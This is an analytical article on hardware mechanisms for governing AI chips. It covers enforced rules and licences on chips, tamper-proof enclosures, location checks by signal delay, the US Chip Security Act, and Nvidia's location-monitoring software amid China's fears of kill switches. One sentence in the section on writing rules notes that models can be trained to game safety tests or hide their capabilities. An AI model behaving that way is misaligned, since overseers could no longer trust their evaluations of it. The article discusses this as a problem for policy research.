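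Petrie and Aarne also suggest different voting thresholds for different changes. Rewriting the whole system might require a large majority, while changing one number within a fixed range might require a smaller one. This would suit graded limits fairly well. For example, the parties could agree in advance that a ceiling on training may move between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and then adjust it in small steps.

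The power to extend old rules can also be abused. If one signature is enough, an approver could publicly sign a new restriction while secretly extending the old rules for its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can threaten to let everyone's chips stop working unless the third makes concessions.

### Common rules and operating licences

Petrie and colleagues distinguish rules, which bind every owner alike, from "discretionary" mechanisms, which let an authority restrict one owner's chips because of something that owner has done. Their main example is a time-limited operating licence, similar to the offline licences Petrie designed earlier. The licence might be required only for risky work, such as very large training runs. If a chip needs a licence for any work, they write, the requirement is "effectively a remote off-switch". They think such a switch is reliable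 only if it works by refusing to renew the licence, because an owner could block a signal telling the chip to stop.

A state deciding whether to accept the chips will care a great deal whether they enforce common rules or depend on a licence. Common rules let it read in advance what its chips will block, and a rival that wants tighter limits usually has to accept the same limits itself. With a licence, the state's computing power depends on what the issuer thinks of its conduct next year.

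A supplier that wants to respond to a minor breach has the opposite interest, because it wants a penalty that falls only on the state responsible. If the parties lower the training ceiling for everyone because one state turned away an inspector, they also punish the states that kept the agreement. Only the licence works as a graded penalty against one party, and it is also the part of the design that a cautious state has most reason to refuse.

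The number of signatures a licence needs determines how many states must refuse to sign before a chip stops. If five states can sign and one signature is enough, all five must refuse. If the licence needs three signatures, three refusals stop the chip, and if it needs all five, any one state can stop it. A high threshold protects a chip's owner from new rules but exposes the owner to losing its licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature to protect against abuse, but a single ally could then keep an offender's chips running.

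They also describe an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power. They don't expect anyone to use this veto regularly. It would be meant to give a lagging state some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

Under a "baseline ruleset", a chip that lost its licence could still do a limited range of work, such as running models that authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model while its government lost the ability to train new ones. But if owners were entitled to keep the baseline, nobody could reliably correct mistakes in it. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, since a generous one would make losing the licence matter little and a very strict one would be close to a shutdown. Finer reductions may also be possible. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle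 AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) reports simulations in which chip hardware could cut AI performance by adjustable amounts, up to about 80%, at little added cost.

### Cost, time and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would ordinarily find a 1–2% cost increase a significant burden. They put this threshold at 5% if regulations require the technology and 20% if it has high-level support. Encryption alone could use up much of the increase developers would accept. They estimate that encrypting all traffic on Nvidia's fast links between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%.

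They think an outside research programme could develop a working version for between $10 million and $100 million. They divide the work into four projects:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a review of existing parts | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of a chip's work | About 24 |
| Automatic checks against the rules | 14 or more |

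The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, possibly more, before anyone combines the parts.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that deployment could take two to four years if the system proved easy to add to existing chips. For new chips, they estimated one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all. A manufacturer that started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between 2030 and 2034. Even if work had started when the paper came out, only the quickest additions to existing chips could have met its goal of large-scale deployment by 2027.

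The goal in the 2024 memo was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept was already under way in August 2024, using ordinary parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a FlexHEG prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in detail.

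Other researchers have built related parts. Some have used existing security features to let an outsider test a model without the outsider seeing the model or its developer seeing the test. WADJET's hardware gate for a small accelerator is another example. None of these projects puts a guarantee processor and a frontier AI chip inside an enclosure that could withstand a hostile government.

### Heat, repairs and other unsolved problems

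An enclosure has to keep people out while letting heat escape, and a single Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts. The enclosure also makes repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians could not open the enclosures, the operator would need spare chips inside them or would have to replace whole units.

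The enclosures may not be strong enough either. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best ones today, though they can't estimate the cost per chip. The 2024 memo had proposed a system so secure that it would need no central register of chips and no human inspections. The 2025 papers call for both, at least for the first versions, because nobody could yet trust the enclosures alone.

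Writing the rules is another research problem. A limit on the number of training operations is fairly easy to express in software, but a requirement that a model be safe is much harder, because developers can train a model to do well on a particular test or to hide what it can do. Petrie and colleagues call robust testing a very difficult open problem.

### Reversing a rule and destroying a chip

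A new rule leaves the hardware intact, so the approvers can reverse it by agreeing to sign another update. But if every approver must sign, any one of them can block the reversal, so a state that accepts a temporary limit may later need its rival's consent to escape it. The parties could presumably avoid this by writing an end date into the rule, since the processor would have a secure clock. As with licences, a new restriction might not take effect until the current version expired.

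Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", under which rules could only become looser. This would fit Finke's idea of a training ceiling that rises as states meet agreed conditions. But a ratchet would be useless as a response to a violation, because nobody could lower the ceiling.

The 2024 memo required that any attempt to get around the checks permanently disable the chip. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues made this optional. At a minimum, a chip that detected tampering would erase its secret keys, after which nobody would trust its reports. Erasing the keys is enough if states only want to verify each other's work. If the chip is meant to enforce rules in the future, Petrie and Aarne argue that it must also disable itself, because otherwise a state that openly left the agreement could open the enclosure and remove the restrictions.

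A chip that has destroyed itself cannot be restored, even if the parties later reach a settlement. The tamper sensors would work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set them off remotely. This should reassure owners who fear a hostile supplier, but a chip could still destroy itself by accident. One fail-safe in the 2024 memo would destroy the chip if its protective system lost power, although the memo also suggests batteries to keep that system running. At $25,000 per H100, a fault that destroyed 10,000 chips would cost $250 million, and the owner would have to wait for replacements.

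### What if one state breaks the system in secret?

A state that found a hidden flaw could bypass the rules on its own chips while its rivals' chips remained restricted. It could then refuse to sign any update that would repair the flaw. Aarne and Petrie accept that this possibility alone might lead major states to reject enforced rules.

Part of their answer is to supervise production. International inspectors would watch the factories and examine about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had altered n devices, the chance of finding at least one would be:

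1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^n

This gives a 63% chance of detection if 1,000 devices are altered, but less than 10% if 100 are. Sampling is therefore better at catching a state that wants to train a large model, which takes many chips, than one that wants to copy a model out of the protected system, which might take only one altered device.

Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly add a way around the rules, but either might be able to stop the other's chips from working by making its own processor misbehave.

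Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to ask when cheating would pay. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, while a catastrophe or losing the AI race is worth 0. Cheating pays if:

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning after cheating first) > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating makes sense only for a state with a better than 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. The threshold depends heavily on how much governments want to win, which is hard to measure.

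Based on the model, Aarne and Petrie also prefer chips that only report on their work, provided that reporting is enough to control the dangers. A state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once if its own chips have no built-in restrictions. If its chips enforced the rules, it would first have to find a way to unlock them while the cheater pulled ahead. But if chips only report, an agreement could collapse very quickly, as both sides turn all their chips to forbidden work.

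### Concentrated power and chips outside the scheme

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main protection against this is to require several major states to approve every rule. Aarne and Petrie would also limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and exempt personal devices. The design would be public, so owners could check it for hidden surveillance.

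Dalrymple's original concept had a stronger safeguard because it permanently limited what future rules could require. For example, no later update could have made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues now think such limits are probably not feasible in early versions, and they doubt that the states in charge would agree to them anyway.

They also argue that governments will accept FlexHEGs only if they see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and that they would then impose some kind of oversight anyway. FlexHEGs could at least make that oversight more private and give more states a say in it. This is a good argument for chips that report, but a weaker one for chips that enforce, because ordinary oversight would not give governments the same power to stop a computation inside someone else's data centre.

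A state that makes its own chips could also leave the scheme by producing ordinary ones again. Aarne and Petrie reply that this would take time, letting other states react, and that no country currently has a complete supply chain for frontier chips. For existing chips, they propose taking a census from manufacturers' records, then carrying out inspections and, where possible, adding guarantee processors. They expect good coverage because a few large companies own most of the chips.

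Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from such a census. Aarne and Petrie concede that perfect coverage is unrealistic. They want to reduce uncounted computing power to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards, and rely on intelligence agencies to find secret data centres. Even if this worked, a state that bought and hid a large stock of ordinary chips just before joining could use them for frontier work for another three or four years.

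## Location checks and the dispute over remote shut-off

A census of AI chips soon goes out of date if owners can move them without telling anyone. Location verification would help keep the census current by checking that a chip is in the country where its owner says it is. Nvidia already has software that does this, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that many foreign cloud companies would have to use it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some kind of location check on advanced chips sent abroad. These checks do not slow a chip down, but in 2025 Chinese regulators suspected that a remote shut-off might come with them.

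### What a timed signal can show

One method measures how long a message takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server records the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in km = 300 × (delay in milliseconds) ÷ 2

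The formula divides by two because the message has to travel to the chip and back. Light travels about a third more slowly through optical fibre than through a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer than the formula's limit.

| Delay | Farthest the chip could be | Farthest through optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

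If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. It therefore cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. Timing the chip's replies to servers in several cities narrows the area further.

A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip. If a chip that used to reply in 5 milliseconds now always takes 40, its owner should explain why, but the delay alone doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip. A chip that stops replying may be in another country, broken, or switched off.

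Timing also works poorly near borders. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is about 20 km from central Singapore, a distance that adds roughly a fifth of a millisecond to a signal's round trip. Ordinary variation in network equipment can easily hide a difference that small. A supplier that wanted to treat Malaysia and Singapore differently would need other evidence, such as inspections.

In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, then at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed checking AI chips this way. The diffusion rule suggested the same method to companies in January 2025.

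Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A company in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Johor over the internet, and the chip will still pass the check. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of supplying Chinese technology firms. A location check could have exposed any of its chips shipped on to China, but not chips that Chinese customers used remotely in Southeast Asia.

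### Why a supplier would need to know

Suppose a supplier lowers one country's allowance from 50,000 H100s to 45,000 as a penalty. If buyers there get 5,000 chips from a neighbouring country, they cancel the cut. A supplier that doesn't know about those chips may conclude that the penalty was too small and increase it, which mostly hurts buyers who obeyed the rules. The supplier may also restrict the neighbour, much as the US government did to Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026.

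With reliable location data, the supplier could count the missing chips against the allowance of the country that received them, without restricting the neighbour's other buyers. It would also know how many chips the target already had, and therefore how much a lower ceiling would hurt it.

Refusing to sell to one customer isn't enough either. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. McGuire's main complaint about the hearing was that Huang did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much a cut in legal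 supply would take away.

### The Chip Security Act

Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate in May 2025. Four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced it in the House on 15 May. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have had to report any credible information that a chip had gone somewhere other than its intended destination or that someone had tampered with it.

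The 2025 bill also ordered a study of further mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which could include slowing them or switching them off. Foster had told Reuters earlier that month that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill did not require this, but anyone who feared a remote shut-off could point to the study and the interview.

Later versions gave Commerce more time and more choice:

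| Version | Deadline after enactment | What an exported chip would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification |
| Draft of August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| Committee text of March 2026 | One year | Reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it |
| Draft of June 2026 | One year | The same |

The August draft, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), still named location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the broader wording by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga's June draft, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), kept that wording.

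The committee's definition of a security mechanism, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's site. Commerce would choose among these options, so it could satisfy the law by sending someone to count the chips, without putting any tracking function in them. The committee's text also calls for verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible at the time.

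Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" visits may give owners time to move chips before an inspector arrives. Commerce could require surprise visits to address this, but the wording doesn't oblige it to. She also thinks a year is too long, given how fast AI is improving.

The requirement covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would apparently not apply to chips already installed abroad unless they changed hands or moved, which is a bigger gap for anyone planning to reduce a country's supply. A supplier would have good records of new purchases but would still have to estimate the older stock.

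### Into the defence bill

Supporters tried to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A news report of 15 July 2026, reproduced in the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026), said the Senate's version would include it alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's remained stalled.

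The chip bills' prospects improved in the autumn, as Congress investigated Nvidia. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. Two days later, McGuire expected Congress to pass three export control measures by the end of the year. He named the AI Overwatch and MATCH acts, and the third is presumably the Chip Security Act.

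Negotiators do not appear to have published a final text by 5 December, so the wording could still change. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the checks.

### Security, larger shipments and doubts about feasibility

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that he described smuggling and theft as continuous. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to vote for the bill on the same grounds. The group is the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China.

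In the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), the sponsors also argue that better detection of smuggling could make export controls more flexible and allow larger, faster shipments to partner countries. A Malaysian operator that could prove where its chips were, for example, might be allowed to buy more. But the findings don't commit Commerce to relaxing any controls, so foreign buyers would accept the checks before knowing whether they would benefit.

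The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has warned that Congress may be mandating something infeasible. But Foster says Nvidia, the industry's largest company, privately told him that the tracking requirements in his bill were technically doable. MIT Technology Review reported his account in November 2026, according to a summary by Newsroom America.

Foster is a sponsor describing a private conversation, so his account would be weak evidence on its own. But Nvidia's software now checks the locations of a large number of chips, which strongly supports his claim about a basic check. The association may still be right about stricter requirements. Software that works for a cooperative customer may not be reliable against a government that owns the building where the chips are kept. Nvidia's ability to check locations also doesn't show that every smaller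 manufacturer can do it within a year.

### Nvidia's checks: from optional to compulsory

On 5 August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give someone hidden access to it. Reber argued that either would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed.

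Reber accepted some forms of remote control, such as the features that let phone owners locate a lost phone or erase its data, because the owner chooses to use them. He objected to a permanent control in the hardware that the owner could neither see nor refuse.

Nvidia followed that distinction in December 2025, when it introduced monitoring software that data centres could choose to install. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said the software would only read information and could not change how a chip worked. It also promised to publish the code for the part customers install so they could inspect it. The software also reports on things like power use and faults, which gives operators their own reasons to run it.

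The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, was largely optional until 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", companies that mostly rent AI chips to developers. The tool will let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* connects the change to the US rule on rented computing power that took effect on 19 November.

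By then, Nvidia needed to show that it was acting on smuggling. The company had earlier seen no evidence of diversion, but at the Senate hearing three days after the announcement, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips for diversion to China, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

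Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia sells every year. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the tool is free, so cost shouldn't stop it spreading. It apparently combines reports from the servers with signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

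The new requirement covers only foreign neoclouds, so it leaves out American companies, as well as government ministries and universities abroad that have their own data centres. McGuire points to a related gap in US export controls, which do not stop Chinese firms in the United States from buying AI chips there. If one of those firms then sends chips abroad, the requirement helps only when the chips end up with a foreign neocloud that has installed the software.

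### When a chip fails the check

If a chip seems to be in the wrong country, Nvidia can ask the customer for an explanation, visit the site, tell BIS or refuse to sell the customer more chips. It says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status, so losing that status is a likely penalty. This could be expensive for a company that advertises itself as an Nvidia partner to attract customers and lenders.

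Nvidia says it has no means of switching off its chips. It said in 2025 that the chips contain no kill switch and that its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, cannot change their settings. Some of Nvidia's separately licensed graphics software slows down without a valid licence, but a chip does not need Fleet Intelligence to run.

These penalties therefore fall on the company that lost the chip, and usually affect its future purchases. The people who now have the chip may never have dealt with Nvidia. If 1,000 chips leave a data centre in Malaysia and reach China, Nvidia can punish the Malaysian operator, but the chips will continue to work at full speed. The operator may itself be a victim of theft, so Nvidia has good reason to ask questions before penalising it.

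An honest operator could also fail the check because of a network fault. Since a failed check does not automatically affect the chip, the operator's customers would not notice. A location check is therefore much safer to introduce than an offline licence, but it is also a weaker deterrent.

*Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) discusses what data the monitoring service collects and what companies renting from these clouds should clarify. A German firm that rents chips for a few weeks has no part in the dispute over smuggling to China, but it may want to know what its provider reports to an American manufacturer.

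### China summons Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, five days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US export rules. The US government had stopped sales of the chip in April, and Nvidia had announced in mid-July that Washington would allow sales again.

The Cyberspace Administration of China cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and provide evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function.

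The regulator published no proof that the H20 contained a shut-off, and neither the Chip Security Act nor the proposed mechanisms had become law. But the regulator's concern had some basis, because American researchers had published designs for licensed chips and a member of Congress had said publicly that unlicensed chips should not start. Nvidia would also find it hard to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contained nothing hidden.

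China then discouraged purchases without announcing a ban. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, when US licences were available again.

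Fear of a shut-off was probably only one reason for that fall. Beijing wanted companies to buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were offended when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States was not selling China its best chips and wanted its developers addicted to American technology. Nvidia blamed politics and stronger competition. The regulator may have believed the security risk was real and also found it a useful argument for buying Chinese chips.

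In July 2026, when the Senate prepared to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing again condemned the move as a danger to supply chains worldwide (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Would buyers still depend on American chips?

Chinese companies seem to have worried less than their government. Some kept buying smuggled Nvidia chips or renting them abroad, despite the legal risks and the lack of normal support. They apparently thought the extra computing power was worth the risk of losing it. Unlike a company, which can plan for the next two years of business, a government has to consider what would happen to banks, hospitals and the armed forces in a war.

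Buyers with no domestic supplier also accepted a lot of American control. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met strict security and reporting requirements. Those requirements are little evidence of whether the same buyers would accept a chip that Washington could shut off remotely.

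Buyers have much less to fear from a location check than from a licence, because the hardware will keep running through a dispute. They may still worry that the check will lead to something stronger. Nvidia controls which firmware its chips will accept, so a government could order it to add a restriction to an update. Owners could refuse the update, but they might then miss security fixes. Publishing the monitoring software's code, as Nvidia promised to do, lets customers see what that program does today, but not what the chip underneath does or what Congress may require in five years.

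Nvidia's own actions have made that worry more reasonable, although it has not moved towards a kill switch. In August 2025, it defended optional monitoring for customers, and 16 months later it required a large group of them to accept the same kind of monitoring.

Even talking about a shut-off harms the supplier. China could respond to suspicion of a remote shut-off by favouring its own manufacturers, whereas Malaysia has no comparable industry. The threat may therefore drive away the buyers Washington most wants to influence and leave it with leverage over countries that were already cooperating. Congress could reduce the damage by stating in the Chip Security Act that the required checks must not disable a chip. That would reassure buyers about the law itself, although a later Congress could change it.
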